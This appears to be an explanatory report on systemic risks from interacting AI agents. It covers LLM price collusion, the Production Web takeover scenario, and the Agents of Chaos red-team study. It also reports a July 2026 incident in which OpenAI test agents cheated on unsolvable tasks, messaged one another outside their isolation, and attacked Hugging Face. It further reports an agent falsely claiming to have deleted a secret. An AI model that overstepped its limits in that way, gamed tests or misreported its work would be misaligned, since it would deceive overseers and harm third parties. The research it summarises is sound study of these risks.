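A firm that uses a large language model doesn't have to wait years for it to learn. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues had used. In each of 300 periods, each model received its costs, notes it had written to itself, and the prices, sales and profits it could observe from the last 100 periods. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention price wars or reveal that the competitor was a computer.

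The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. The first repeated that the model should not undermine profitability. The second mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Prices were above the competitive level with both, but much higher with the first, and profits came close to a monopolist's. The reminder about undercutting added no information, since models without it gave the right answer when asked. A manager could easily pick the more harmful wording without realising that it mattered.

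To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues searched 88,419 sentences from the models' plans. Only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were about avoiding one. The researchers then restarted the runs from early periods with the models' notes replaced by a sentence about avoiding price wars, and the models set substantially higher prices. This is strong evidence that such notes can raise prices. But the models rarely wrote them unprompted, so concern about price wars may explain only part of the original result.

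The August 2026 version of Fish and colleagues' paper reports that the newer GPT-5.2 produced results similar to GPT-4's. The findings also held when demand was uneven and when the firms used different pricing agents. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a related experiment in which firms run by language models divided up a market by specialising in different products, again without communicating. All of these results come from simulations. Fish and colleagues report that Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI pricing tools, but that does not mean the airlines' tools collude.

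### How much harm it does

In the simulated market, a price of 1.78 is about a fifth above the competitive price. The effect on petrol prices is much smaller, because a station's margin is only a small part of what drivers pay. Small overcharges add up across millions of purchases, and customers may never know they are paying them.

This is still far from a catastrophe. The price of the book about flies could rise without limit because neither program took sales into account. Learning from profit discourages a program from pricing far above the monopoly level, because that would drive away too many customers. Owners can also lower prices at any time. Like most real cases so far, this one provides evidence of a mechanism but not of how large its effects could be.

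### The missing agreement

Competition authorities usually have to prove that firms made an agreement. High prices alone are not enough, because they can have innocent causes. A firm that adopts pricing software on its own breaks no competition law in most jurisdictions, according to Clark and Ershov, even if the result looks like a cartel. Authorities have tolerated this gap partly because human managers find it very hard to collude without talking. A remedy is also hard to design, since a court can't sensibly order a shop to ignore its competitors' prices.

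One proposal is for an authority to run a suspect program in a simulated market, which it could not do with a human manager, and look for a rule that punishes price cuts. But shops also match each other's price cuts when they are competing. And if Lopes de Moraes and De Losso are right, programs can keep prices high without such a rule, so the authority would have to test the firms' programs together. A language model may not have a written pricing rule to examine.

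Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested in 2018 that if evidence of harm grew, firms that had broken competition law might have to prove that their algorithm had not contributed, and software suppliers might share liability. In 2026 Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official quoted by Fish and colleagues, warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." But that warning applies only where there is an offence, and companies whose pricing programs learn independently may not have committed one.

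### RealPage and shared software

The law is easier to apply when competitors get their pricing software from the same supplier. RealPage, a US company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department and several states accused it of using landlords' confidential data to push rents up. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the state's Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas.

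A federal judge approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. RealPage agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to stop using non-public data from other landlords to calculate rents, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*.

Renters had brought their own lawsuits against RealPage and dozens of landlords. In October 2026 a federal judge in Tennessee gave final approval to settlements worth about $360 million, according to *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals* (Monterose, 2026). The settling companies also agreed to change their business practices. They deny wrongdoing, and the court never decided who was right, according to the official settlement website, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation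 (No. II)* (Angeion Group). A legal expert quoted in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) called the outcome "not the final word necessarily".

Two states have also passed laws on shared pricing software. New York's law, in force since December 2025, bars landlords from setting rents on the recommendation of software that combines data from several landlords. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers pricing algorithms in every industry if two or more firms use them and they draw on competitors' data. It prohibits using such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing another firm into adopting the prices the algorithm recommends.

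California's definition might cover two shops that use the same language model, but a claim against them would still require a conspiracy or coercion. The two states' laws and the two RealPage settlements would not stop two shops from each training its own program on publicly visible prices.

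## The Production Web: a fictional economy that people cannot stop

The owner of a pricing program can lower the price or switch the program off. Critch and Russell tell two fictional stories in which such corrections stop working. Both illustrate diffusion of responsibility, which is Type 1 in their decision tree.

In Self-Fulfilling Pessimism, scientists release a program that answers questions about a person using information anyone can find or buy, such as social media posts and shopping records. Employers ask it whether an applicant is likely to be arrested in the next year. Courts try to ban the practice on privacy grounds but struggle to build a case because the information is public. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some of them steal to meet basic needs. The police use the same program to decide whom to investigate. Because unemployment predicts property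 crime, the program directs them to the people employers turned away. People discuss the arrests on social media, the program takes in the posts, and its predictions about those people become more pessimistic.

Nobody in this story needs to be malicious, and the program might pass an accuracy test. When it predicts that people will be arrested, employers turn them away, and the police then arrest more of them, so the predictions look correct. An employer that checked the predictions against police records would not see that its own rejections had contributed to the arrests.

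The Production Web extends the idea from one group to all of humanity. Competing companies sell "management assistant" software that studies a firm's cash flow and messages, then recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all their work, and one company adapts it to write software, including upgrades to the assistant itself. Within a few years, software and robots can do almost any job faster and more cheaply than people. Goods become cheap, most workers who lose their jobs receive generous severance pay, and life improves in almost every country. Companies that keep people in charge can't match their rivals' prices, so they automate or close.

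Automated companies in materials, construction, property, utilities and freight then begin to trade mainly with one another. With new factories whose robots can build almost anything, they need no input from anyone else. Their software learned its goals by imitating human executives. It pursues a mixture of profit, size, market share and status, but nobody can easily read those goals from the software, and auditors find no records they can follow. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot stop them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen run low. In the best ending, people manage to shut the companies down and face decades of hardship, possibly including famine, while in the worst they fight the companies or die out.

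### The argument in four steps

Critch and Russell's analysis of the story comes down to four steps:

1. AI spreads while it is useful to the people who adopt it.
2. Competition leads companies to hand control to AI, because automation speeds up their own work and because they can close deals faster with other automated companies.
3. People cannot agree on when, or how much, to slow the process down.
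4. Once automated companies supply one another with everything they need, neither their sales nor their purchases give them a reason to protect people, and they eventually do harm.

The companies in step 4 don't set out to hurt anyone. Critch and Russell compare them with algal blooms, which live on sunlight and materials from the sea and sometimes produce toxins that harm other sea life and swimmers. They also point out that people built the fossil fuel industry and now find it very difficult to shut down or even regulate.

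The argument leads to catastrophe only if every step holds, so someone could accept that companies will automate almost everything and still reject the ending.

### A process that does not depend on who carries it out

Critch had told an earlier version of the story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a 2021 forum post. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to continue no matter which people or machines carry out its parts. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because the people at the front and back can swap places without changing where the group ends up. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may be easier than persuading one member to stay away.

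Critch tells several versions of the Production Web story. Managers lose their jobs before engineers in one version and after them in another. In one, the companies abandon slow human-run banks for digital currencies. In another, some banks automate to keep up and governments demand more detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom, and stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. In a fast version, automated organisations that broker deals by email reach almost every major company within 150 days. All of the versions end with human extinction, but this is not evidence about real economies, because Critch chose the endings.

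He also applies the idea to war. Two countries each threaten to annihilate the other if a detection system reports an attack, and one day a system malfunctions. In one version the system retaliates automatically, and in the other, officers watch the system and follow standing orders to retaliate. Having a person carry out the last step makes no difference if that person has the same instructions as the machine.

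In the Production Web, competitive pressure keeps the process going. A toy calculation shows how strong this pressure can be. Suppose two firms start with equal output. One automates fully and grows by 20 per cent a year, while the other keeps people in charge and grows by 10 per cent. These rates are invented for illustration. After 20 years:

- the faster firm's output has grown by a factor of 1.2²⁰, or about 38.3
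- the slower firm's output has grown by a factor of 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7
- the faster firm's share of the pair's output is 38.3 ÷ (38.3 + 6.7), or about 85 per cent.

The slower firm has grown to nearly seven times its original size, but it has become a small part of the market, and its owners have a strong reason to copy their rival long before then. The argument depends heavily on how much growth a company gives up by keeping people in control. If the slower firm grew by 19 per cent a year, the faster one would have only about 54 per cent of the pair's output after 20 years.

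Critch sees two ways to intervene. Developers can give each AI system strong preferences against pushing people aside, or society can reduce the competitive pressure and create more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another. He thinks both are valuable and arguably necessary.

### Companies run by AI agents

There is good evidence for the first step, because companies already adopt AI when it is profitable, as the German petrol stations with pricing software seem to have done. There is much less evidence that companies gain from handing over control altogether, and most of it comes from small experiments.

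The journalist Evan Ratliff set up a company called HurumoAI and gave AI agents nearly every job, including co-chief executive. According to *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026), the agents often gave a human intern tasks and then forgot they had. One agent reported that the performance of the company's app had improved by 40 per cent when no development had taken place. Ratliff estimated that the agents made up a tenth of what they told him, and each invention stayed in their memory as fact. When he joked about a company outing, they exchanged more than 150 messages in two hours about venues and dates, using up $30 of credit before he shut them down. By May 2026 the app had some users, but the company had made no money.

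Andon Labs has gone further by opening businesses for AI agents to run. At its San Francisco shop, an agent called Luna chooses the goods and sets the prices, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Shopifreaks' *Andon Labs scales its AI-run vending machine experiment into autonomous AI-operated stores* (2026) reports that Luna interviewed job applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers. In Stockholm, another of the company's agents ordered 120 eggs for a café, although the café had no stove. The agent suggested using the high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode, according to the company's account, quoted in Willison (2026).

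PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* describes an earlier vending business that ended with a loss of more than $1,000. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, later concluded that the agents still needed substantial human support. Luna seems to handle money better. Andon's co-founder said that earlier vending agents did not realise how close they were to bankruptcy and kept buying, while Luna has a better idea of how much money it has. But Luna also wrongly told a reporter that the shop sold tea.

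Given this record, a company that put agents in charge of everything would probably lose to one that kept competent people, so competition currently discourages companies from handing over full control. That could change quickly. Andon Labs went from one vending machine to shops and cafés in about a year, and developers often replace the underlying models within months.

### Agents that trade with agents

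The second step also assumes that automated companies will prefer to deal with one another. Researchers have begun to study markets in which agents represent both sides. In *Project Deal*, Anthropic ran a marketplace for a week in its San Francisco office, where agents bought and sold goods for employees, partly to see whether stronger models would have an advantage. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found large differences in the quality of the deals that models obtained for their users. If that holds in real markets, anyone with a weak agent has a reason to pay for a better one, which is the kind of pressure the second step describes.

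*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) repeats an experiment on markets where sellers know more than buyers, using AI agents in place of people. In the original experiment, 50 to 60 per cent of sellers took part, and trade was not very concentrated. Participation among the agents was often close to 100 per cent, and trade was much more concentrated. Some self-interested buyer agents kept returning to sellers even though these buyers would have earned more by staying out of the market. This is a small piece of evidence that agents may keep trading after the trades stop benefiting the people they represent.

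These results do not show that automated companies would drift away from human interests over many years. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market made up entirely of AI agents, users' losses come from their agents' mistakes, since the researchers did not give the agents conflicting incentives. The agents also do not learn from earlier deals. Neither experiment tests whether agents would choose automated partners over human ones, so that part of the second step remains conjecture.

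Some of the infrastructure for such trade already exists. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) lists technical standards that let agents reach a resource, pay for it and check whom they are dealing with, but none for deciding who gets the resource when many agents want it. Human markets often use auctions for this. If nobody designs a rule for agents, the fastest or richest agents may take what they want.

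Outsiders will also need records they can trust. *BazaarBench* (2026) is a test market that checks agents' claims and actions against records of each item's owner and condition and of what the agents have already promised. A platform can record a sale as complete even though the seller misdescribed the goods. Researchers can detect the misdescription in the test market because they control the records, but the auditors in the Production Web have nothing readable to check.

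### Could people agree to slow down?

The third step is a prediction about politics, and the precedents are mixed. Critch and Russell mention that regulation largely solved the problem of lead in food, which can slowly damage mental health even in amounts too small for anyone to notice the harm from a single meal. So people can act together against gradual harm. But food regulators can test products and require shops to keep legible records, while the Production Web assumes that governments have lost that ability.

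In the discussion under Critch's post, Carl Shulman argued that a few governments could force a slowdown. Governments already regulate companies for reasons much less serious than extinction, and they have so far avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. They would also learn of the danger in time if their AI advisers were honest. Critch was less confident. He put the chance of a race to the bottom between two or more cultures, ending in human extinction this century, at 10 per cent or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3 per cent at most. Both figures are personal judgements and don't come from a model or data.

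The disagreement is partly about whether nuclear war or climate change is the better precedent. Nuclear war would be sudden and obviously disastrous, which helps leaders agree to avoid it. Critch expects people to lose control in steps too small to prompt leaders to negotiate. That would be more like climate change, where agreement has been much harder.

### Where would the harm enter?

The final step has the least evidence, because no self-sufficient group of automated companies exists. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought the argument failed at this step. An AI that really served its company's shareholders, he argued, would automate, trade with other automated companies and grow as fast as they do. But shareholders need food and oxygen. If these ran short, the AI would use the company's resources to secure them, and an honest AI chief executive would tell the board about the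 danger. If the shareholders died anyway, Christiano argued, their AI systems must have been misaligned, and researchers already work on misalignment.

Critch replied that each company's AI could start out serving its board well and then drift. At first, the AI meets the board regularly to check that its decisions match the members' wishes. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without consulting it. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match the members' wishes less well, but the board is afraid of falling behind competitors. Every board would like the others to stop doing this, but none manages to arrange it, which Critch calls a bargaining failure.

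He also prefers to treat alignment as a matter of degree. A system that is 0.9999 aligned could still be unsafe, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. This calculation applies to a company only if each small error builds on the last and nobody corrects any of them.

Christiano was not persuaded. To him, an AI that keeps its owners content from day to day while drifting further from what they want is a central example of misalignment. He also doubted that protecting people would cost a company much. In his example, most investors save 99 per cent of their income and one person saves 95 per cent. He estimated that this person's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the savings rate, the share falls by only about a third, which strengthens his point.

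Critch and Christiano disagree about the gap in the growth calculation. Critch thinks companies that neglect human interests gain small advantages that add up. Christiano thinks the advantages are too small to matter unless alignment turns out to be hard. Nobody has measured them, and today's agent-run shops are too unreliable to base an estimate on.

Rohin Shah compared Critch's story with a similar one by Christiano and concluded that both depend on two failures: the AI systems do not quite do what people intend, and people fail to coordinate. He thought the story would no longer be very plausible if either failure were absent. He guessed that technical researchers should currently favour work on alignment, but thought each researcher's own interests mattered more to the choice.

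Shah's view is convincing because it explains why Critch and Christiano could find the same story plausible and still disagree about the remedy. But the two failures are connected. Shulman pointed out that competition is the main reason anyone would give a poorly aligned system enough freedom to cause a catastrophe, so easing competition could also give developers time to improve alignment.

### Gradual disempowerment

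The Production Web story barely explains why voters and consumers fail to protect themselves. Kulveit et al. (2025) take up that question in *Position*, a conference paper arguing that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state bit by bit, without any AI system seizing power. They call this gradual disempowerment.

Governments have looked after citizens partly because they needed citizens' work and taxes. A state that no longer depends on its citizens' labour has little incentive to represent them. AI systems could also produce more of what people read and watch, making it harder for them to organise against these changes. Economic power affects politics and culture, which also affect the economy, so when people lose influence in one area, they can lose more of it in the others. Kulveit et al. say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this,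 and that making individual AI systems do what their designers intend would not be enough.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson objects that people would still own the capital. Wages might disappear, but owners would receive income from their assets and could have AI invest it for them. Governments could tax AI systems' earnings. He accepts that most people might lose power to a small group of owners, executives and officials, but doubts that this group would lose power too, because its members could ask truthful AI systems what was coming and act together. He guesses that everyone losing power despite technically aligned AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

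Jan Kulveit replied that property rights are only as secure as the state that enforces them. His example was Britain's tax authority, which collects money in the king's name although the king has very little say in how it is spent. An AI system might similarly serve an institution rather than the people who nominally run it. Another commenter answered that English kings were forced to give up their power. Charles I was beheaded after he tried to rule against Parliament, and his successors gave up power under the threat of revolt. The example supports Kulveit's point that people can keep formal control after losing real power, but it is much weaker evidence that this can happen peacefully.

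Davidson also tried to build the most convincing version of the argument. In this scenario, about 20 companies develop leading AI models and hundreds more adapt them. The AI systems do not seek power, but they are not fully aligned. People increasingly choose assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks. Those who want the truth use less AI, so their share of the economy shrinks. Davidson finds the scenario coherent but doubts that such mild misalignment would last, because millions of AI systems could spend years working on a solution.

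Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises this kind of scenario from a sociological viewpoint. He argues that the feedback in it only ever makes matters worse, whereas real people organise, resist and change their behaviour in response to what they expect. For example, a bank can fail simply because its customers believe it will. This is a fair criticism of a smooth decline, but it applies less to the Production Web, where regulators and worried citizens do resist and fail. Resistance is also not entirely reassuring, since Jedlička thinks some of the worst disruption could come from social conflict over AI before the most advanced systems arrive.

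Davidson suggests postponing much of the work on gradual disempowerment until the problem begins to appear, since a slow process gives people time to understand it. That makes sense only if people can still reverse the handover once they notice the harm. Ratliff could shut down his agents after they had used up two hours and $30, but shutting down the Production Web could bring famine. People would therefore need to maintain alternatives to automated suppliers before any harm appeared.

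## Experiments with language-model agents that share servers and messages

Researchers can observe a few AI agents that share a chat server, though nobody can observe an economy of automated companies. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in February 2026 in which twenty AI researchers worked with six agents. Many of the researchers tried to make the agents fail.

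The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to tools, messaging and a memory that the agent can edit. Each agent had an email account and its own virtual machine, on which it was allowed to run any command. The agents talked to people and to one another on Discord, a chat service. Four of the agents used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

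Every agent had an owner with authority over it, but other people could also message it. OpenClaw's security recommendations warn against this arrangement, so the agents were more exposed than they would be in a careful company. They also acted less independently than the set-up allowed. People started most of the agents' actions, and the agents often asked for detailed instructions even after their owners had told them to act alone.

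### Failures that needed only one agent

An agent called Ash agreed to keep a researcher's password secret from its owner. When the researcher asked it to delete the email about the secret, Ash had no tool for deleting messages, so with the researcher's approval it wiped its own email set-up and reported that the secret was gone. The owner then found the message still in the online mailbox.

Another agent refused to give out a Social Security number but handed over the full email that contained it. Ash gave a researcher 124 email records, most of them unrelated to him. One researcher disabled an email server by sending about ten large attachments.

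On the project's website, Shapira et al. list ten vulnerabilities and six cases of safe behaviour. Eight of the ten vulnerabilities needed only one agent and the person talking to it; the exceptions are a message loop and the spread of hostile instructions. Most of the study's failures are therefore evidence about individual agents with too much access and too little judgement.

Responsibility was still hard to assign. Shapira and colleagues name five parties who might be responsible for the wiped email set-up: the researcher who made the request, the agent, the owner who had not restricted access, the developers of OpenClaw, and the company that trained the model. Responsibility can be diffuse even with a single AI system if enough people were involved in building and using it.

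### What a second agent added

In one test, a researcher got hostile instructions into a set of rules that the agent Ash followed. Ash then removed people from the chat server and tried to persuade other agents to shut down. It also shared the rules with another agent without being asked. The study does not describe the second agent acting on them, so it demonstrates only one step in a possible spread between agents.

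Ash did better when an attack was easier to recognise. It refused to broadcast a message designed to make other agents leak information and spread a false alarm, and it rejected more than 14 variations of another attack that used fake signs of authority.

The two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, had the same owner. A researcher emailed both, claiming to be the owner and saying an impostor had taken over his accounts. Both agents correctly refused to believe it, but they checked by asking the owner's Discord account, which an impostor would have controlled if the story had been true. They then congratulated each other on Discord for catching the trick. Either agent could have made this mistake alone, but their agreement made a worthless check look like two independent ones.

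The message loop between Ash and another agent, Flux, is the study's best-known interaction failure. A researcher told the two agents to answer each other's messages and always ask a further question. They did so for about one hour on 8 February, then stopped the loop themselves. In the first version of *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira and colleagues reported that the loop lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. They corrected the duration in a later version that links to the original logs.

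An earlier incident inspired the test. The owner panicked and shut down Flux because he thought his agents were stuck in an endless exchange, but a person had been prompting them every few messages. If researchers with complete logs can misjudge what two agents are doing, an outside investigator will have a harder time working out what many agents are doing.

In a stranger failure that lasted six minutes, Flux mistook its own messages in a shared channel for those of a second copy of itself and began publishing its source code to compare itself with the supposed copy. Ash correctly diagnosed the confusion but did nothing about it.

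### How often does this happen?

The study cannot answer this, and Shapira and colleagues did not intend it to. They wanted to show that certain failures are possible, which takes only one example of each. The researchers kept trying until they found a failure, and they did not record every unsuccessful attempt. Several of them tried and failed to impersonate Ash's owner before one succeeded.

The refusals are also weak evidence. If an agent gave in to 19 per cent of attacks, and each attempt were independent, it would still refuse 14 in a row about 5 per cent of the time (0.81¹⁴ ≈ 0.05). Fourteen straight refusals therefore don't rule out an unacceptably high failure rate.

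An experiment with six agents built on two models is weak evidence about larger groups, such as the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Hammond and colleagues complain that developers test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. Testing agents in groups is one possible safeguard, but it would take many repeated runs to estimate a failure rate.

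More controlled experiments have isolated particular ways a group of agents can fail. They are less realistic, but researchers can repeat them and count the results.

### Errors that grow along a chain

In the news-rewriting experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, accuracy fell below 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. Starting from 96 per cent, each rewrite needs to lose only about 6 per cent of what was still correct to produce this result:

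0.96 × 0.94⁸ ≈ 0.59

At the same rate, only about 28 per cent would be correct after 20 rewrites. A reader comparing each version with the previous one would notice few errors.

GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer ones probably lose less accuracy with each rewrite. But a lower error rate only lets agents safely form a longer chain. At a loss of 0.5 per cent per rewrite, accuracy would fall to the same point after about 100 rewrites, assuming the rate stays constant and nobody goes back to the original article.

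An agent can also start a chain with a false report. Ash said it had deleted a secret when it had not, and another agent reading this would have had no reason to doubt it.

Doug and Mira show how a chain can correct itself. At a researcher's request, Doug taught Mira how to download research papers. The instructions failed because Mira's machine was set up differently. Mira noticed that the file it had downloaded was suspiciously small, found that it was not the paper, and reported the problem. After a few more attempts, the two found a method that worked. Mira could catch the error because it had a file to inspect, whereas GPT-3.5 saw only the previous version of the article.

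### Five agents and one lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the 54 per cent survival figure that Hammond and colleagues cite for shared resources. In its simulation, GovSim, five copies of a language model fish the same lake for 12 months. After each month's catch, the remaining fish double, up to a limit of 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock is lost for good. The five agents can therefore take 10 tons each every month without running out.

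A small excess is enough to destroy the lake. If one agent takes 11 tons and the other four keep to 10, the stock at the start of each month is:

100, 98, 94, 86, 70, 38

In the sixth month, the agents try to catch 51 tons of fish, but only 38 remain. The shortfall more than doubles each month, so the fish stock looks healthy until shortly before it collapses.

The best model, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for the full 12 months in 8 of 15 runs across the lake, pasture and polluted-river scenarios. Eight of the thirteen models in the main results never did so. Piatti and colleagues attribute many of the failures to the models' inability to work out how their catch would affect the group over time. When a newcomer interested only in its own profit joined a group that had already learned to cooperate, GPT-4o's survival rate fell from 53 to 33 per cent. Agents that could talk to each other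 overused the resource 21 per cent less than those that could not, and in one run the others persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

Newer models do much better at a similar game when all the agents have equal power. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that five additional models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini-3.1-Flash, all achieved a 100 per cent survival rate. But when one agent, the "king", had power over the others, the survival rate fell to zero for three of the five models, whether or not the king could misrepresent information. Gemini-3.1-Flash still achieved 100 per cent when the king could not misrepresent information.

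Scarcity is another weak point. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, changed GovSim so that each agent needs seven units of fish per round and drops out permanently if it cannot get them from its catch or savings. In half of the runs, the agents could write their own laws as short computer programs and pass them by majority vote. Rehm tested eight models in 40 runs for each combination:

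| Supply of fish | All 12 rounds without starvation: no laws | With laws | At least one agent left after 12 rounds: no laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than enough | 52.5% | 75.0% | 72.5% | 85.0% |
| Barely enough | 5.0% | 5.0% | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| Too little for five | 0.0% | 2.5% | 20.0% | 25.0% |

The first pair of columns uses a stricter standard than the 2024 survival rate, so the similar figures of about 53 per cent do not mean that models have stopped improving. Laws seemed to help when fish were plentiful, but the gain was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for the six comparisons.

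When there was too little for everyone, the agents often proposed laws to exile a member, which could have saved the rest, but they almost never passed them. Across all three levels of supply, only 1.6 per cent of proposals passed when the preview named the agent to be exiled. Rehm then put one such law to the vote repeatedly. It won 8 per cent of votes when the preview named the agent to be exiled and 55 per cent when the removal would happen later. Agents that write their own rules may therefore approve a harm because the ballot does not make it obvious. In a separate test, a shared reserve of 100 units raised the rate of survival without starvation from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent, mostly because the agents voted to share it instead of exiling anyone.

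Hammond and colleagues did not expect conflict over shared resources to fade as models improve. The recent results contradict that expectation when agents have equal power and plenty to share, but support it when power is unequal. They also show that conflict depends heavily on the rules the agents operate under, which a system's designers can choose.

### Copies with the same blind spot

Correlated failure makes a second checker less useful, and the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose two agents check for attacks, each misses a share p of them, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss an attack is:

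p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two checkers each miss 10 per cent of problems and their misses are uncorrelated, both will miss the same problem 1 per cent of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 5.5 per cent. With a correlation of 1, it is 10 per cent, because the second checker catches nothing that the first one misses.

Doug and Mira come close to the last case. They ran on the same model, served the same owner and relied on the same Discord account to confirm who he was. If the owner had really lost control of that account, both would have trusted whoever had taken it over.

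Copies can also share a supplier. When Quinn, another of the six agents, worked on politically sensitive subjects such as a Hong Kong court case, the service that provided its model, Kimi K2.5, repeatedly cut its answers short with an "unknown error". An owner who replaced Quinn with another agent on the same service would probably have had the same problem. Neither example can be used to estimate ρ for models from different companies, which may still share training data.

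Different models behave differently. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared twelve models with people in standard economic games. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Cooperation rates range from 20 to 50 per cent across human studies, but every model either cooperated far more often or never cooperated.

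In another game, players decide how much to pay into a common fund, and people typically pay less as the game goes on. Only one of the twelve models reproduced this decline. When a simple program that contributes when others do played the game, its contributions fell from 48 to 7 per cent of its budget, so the game's setup did not prevent a decline.

These results are encouraging for groups of cooperative copies, but they also make human experience a poor guide to how such groups will behave. A human group usually includes some people who won't go along with an idea, whether it is good or bad. If all the agents are copies, a change in the situation may change how all of them behave at once. This could explain why three models in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* went from complete success to complete failure, although the power given to one agent may be enough to explain the collapse.

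### From a test server to a power grid

In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), of the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, consider how such failures could affect a large part of society. They are interested in emergent behaviour, which arises from the interaction of a system's parts and can't be deduced from the parts alone. Some of the harms are sudden, such as a widespread blackout caused by a mistake in an AI-run electricity network. Others are gradual, such as social media algorithms increasing political polarisation.

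To find these risks, Darius and colleagues reviewed earlier research and constructed two scenarios, then sorted the risks into a taxonomy. The scenarios contain five patterns:

- In a "smart" electricity grid, trading agents follow one another and make prices unstable.
- Agents in the energy market keep prices high without an agreement.
- Different kinds of agents interact and produce chaotic prices.
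- Agents on the grid develop a way of communicating that nobody designed.
- In a welfare system, agents end up scoring people although nobody set out to build a scoring system.

The evidence for these patterns is uneven. Financial authorities have warned about the first. Pricing programs have already learned the second in simulations, and evidence from German petrol stations suggests that it may also happen in real markets. An electricity regulator can use the scenarios to decide what to look for, but not to estimate how likely it is.

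The agents in *Agents of Chaos* passed on judgements about people and about one another, which is a small, real example of something like the fifth pattern. One agent, Doug, noticed that a researcher had made the same suspicious request to it and to another agent, Mira, which had complied. Doug warned Mira, and the two agreed on a more cautious policy without being told to by a person. This is some of the best evidence in the study that a group of agents can be safer than its members are individually.

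But agents can spread false accusations in the same way. Ash posted its account of the email incident on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that gained 2.6 million registered agents in its first weeks. An agent outside the laboratory then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing the password, although the researcher had shared it willingly.

After the two weeks ended, a researcher posing as Ash's owner made up an emergency that included an accusation against a named man. Ash emailed the accusation to its entire contact list. It also tried to post it on Moltbook, but its account had been suspended for an unrelated reason. Within minutes, several recipients contacted the researcher to ask about the email. An agent deciding on someone's welfare payments might add such an accusation to their file without asking about it.

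## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. No person told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI describes the incident as the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation.

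Most of the evidence comes from two investigations, both published on 26 August. OpenAI summarised its own investigation in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied how the agents worked together in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

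### Tasks with no solution

The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and ran at least tens of thousands of agents in parallel, many for several days. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

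ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to come up:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

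Agents that could not solve their tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave each other messages in a software service they all used. On the evening of 8 July, one agent asked for help with a task it had concluded was impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!" By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

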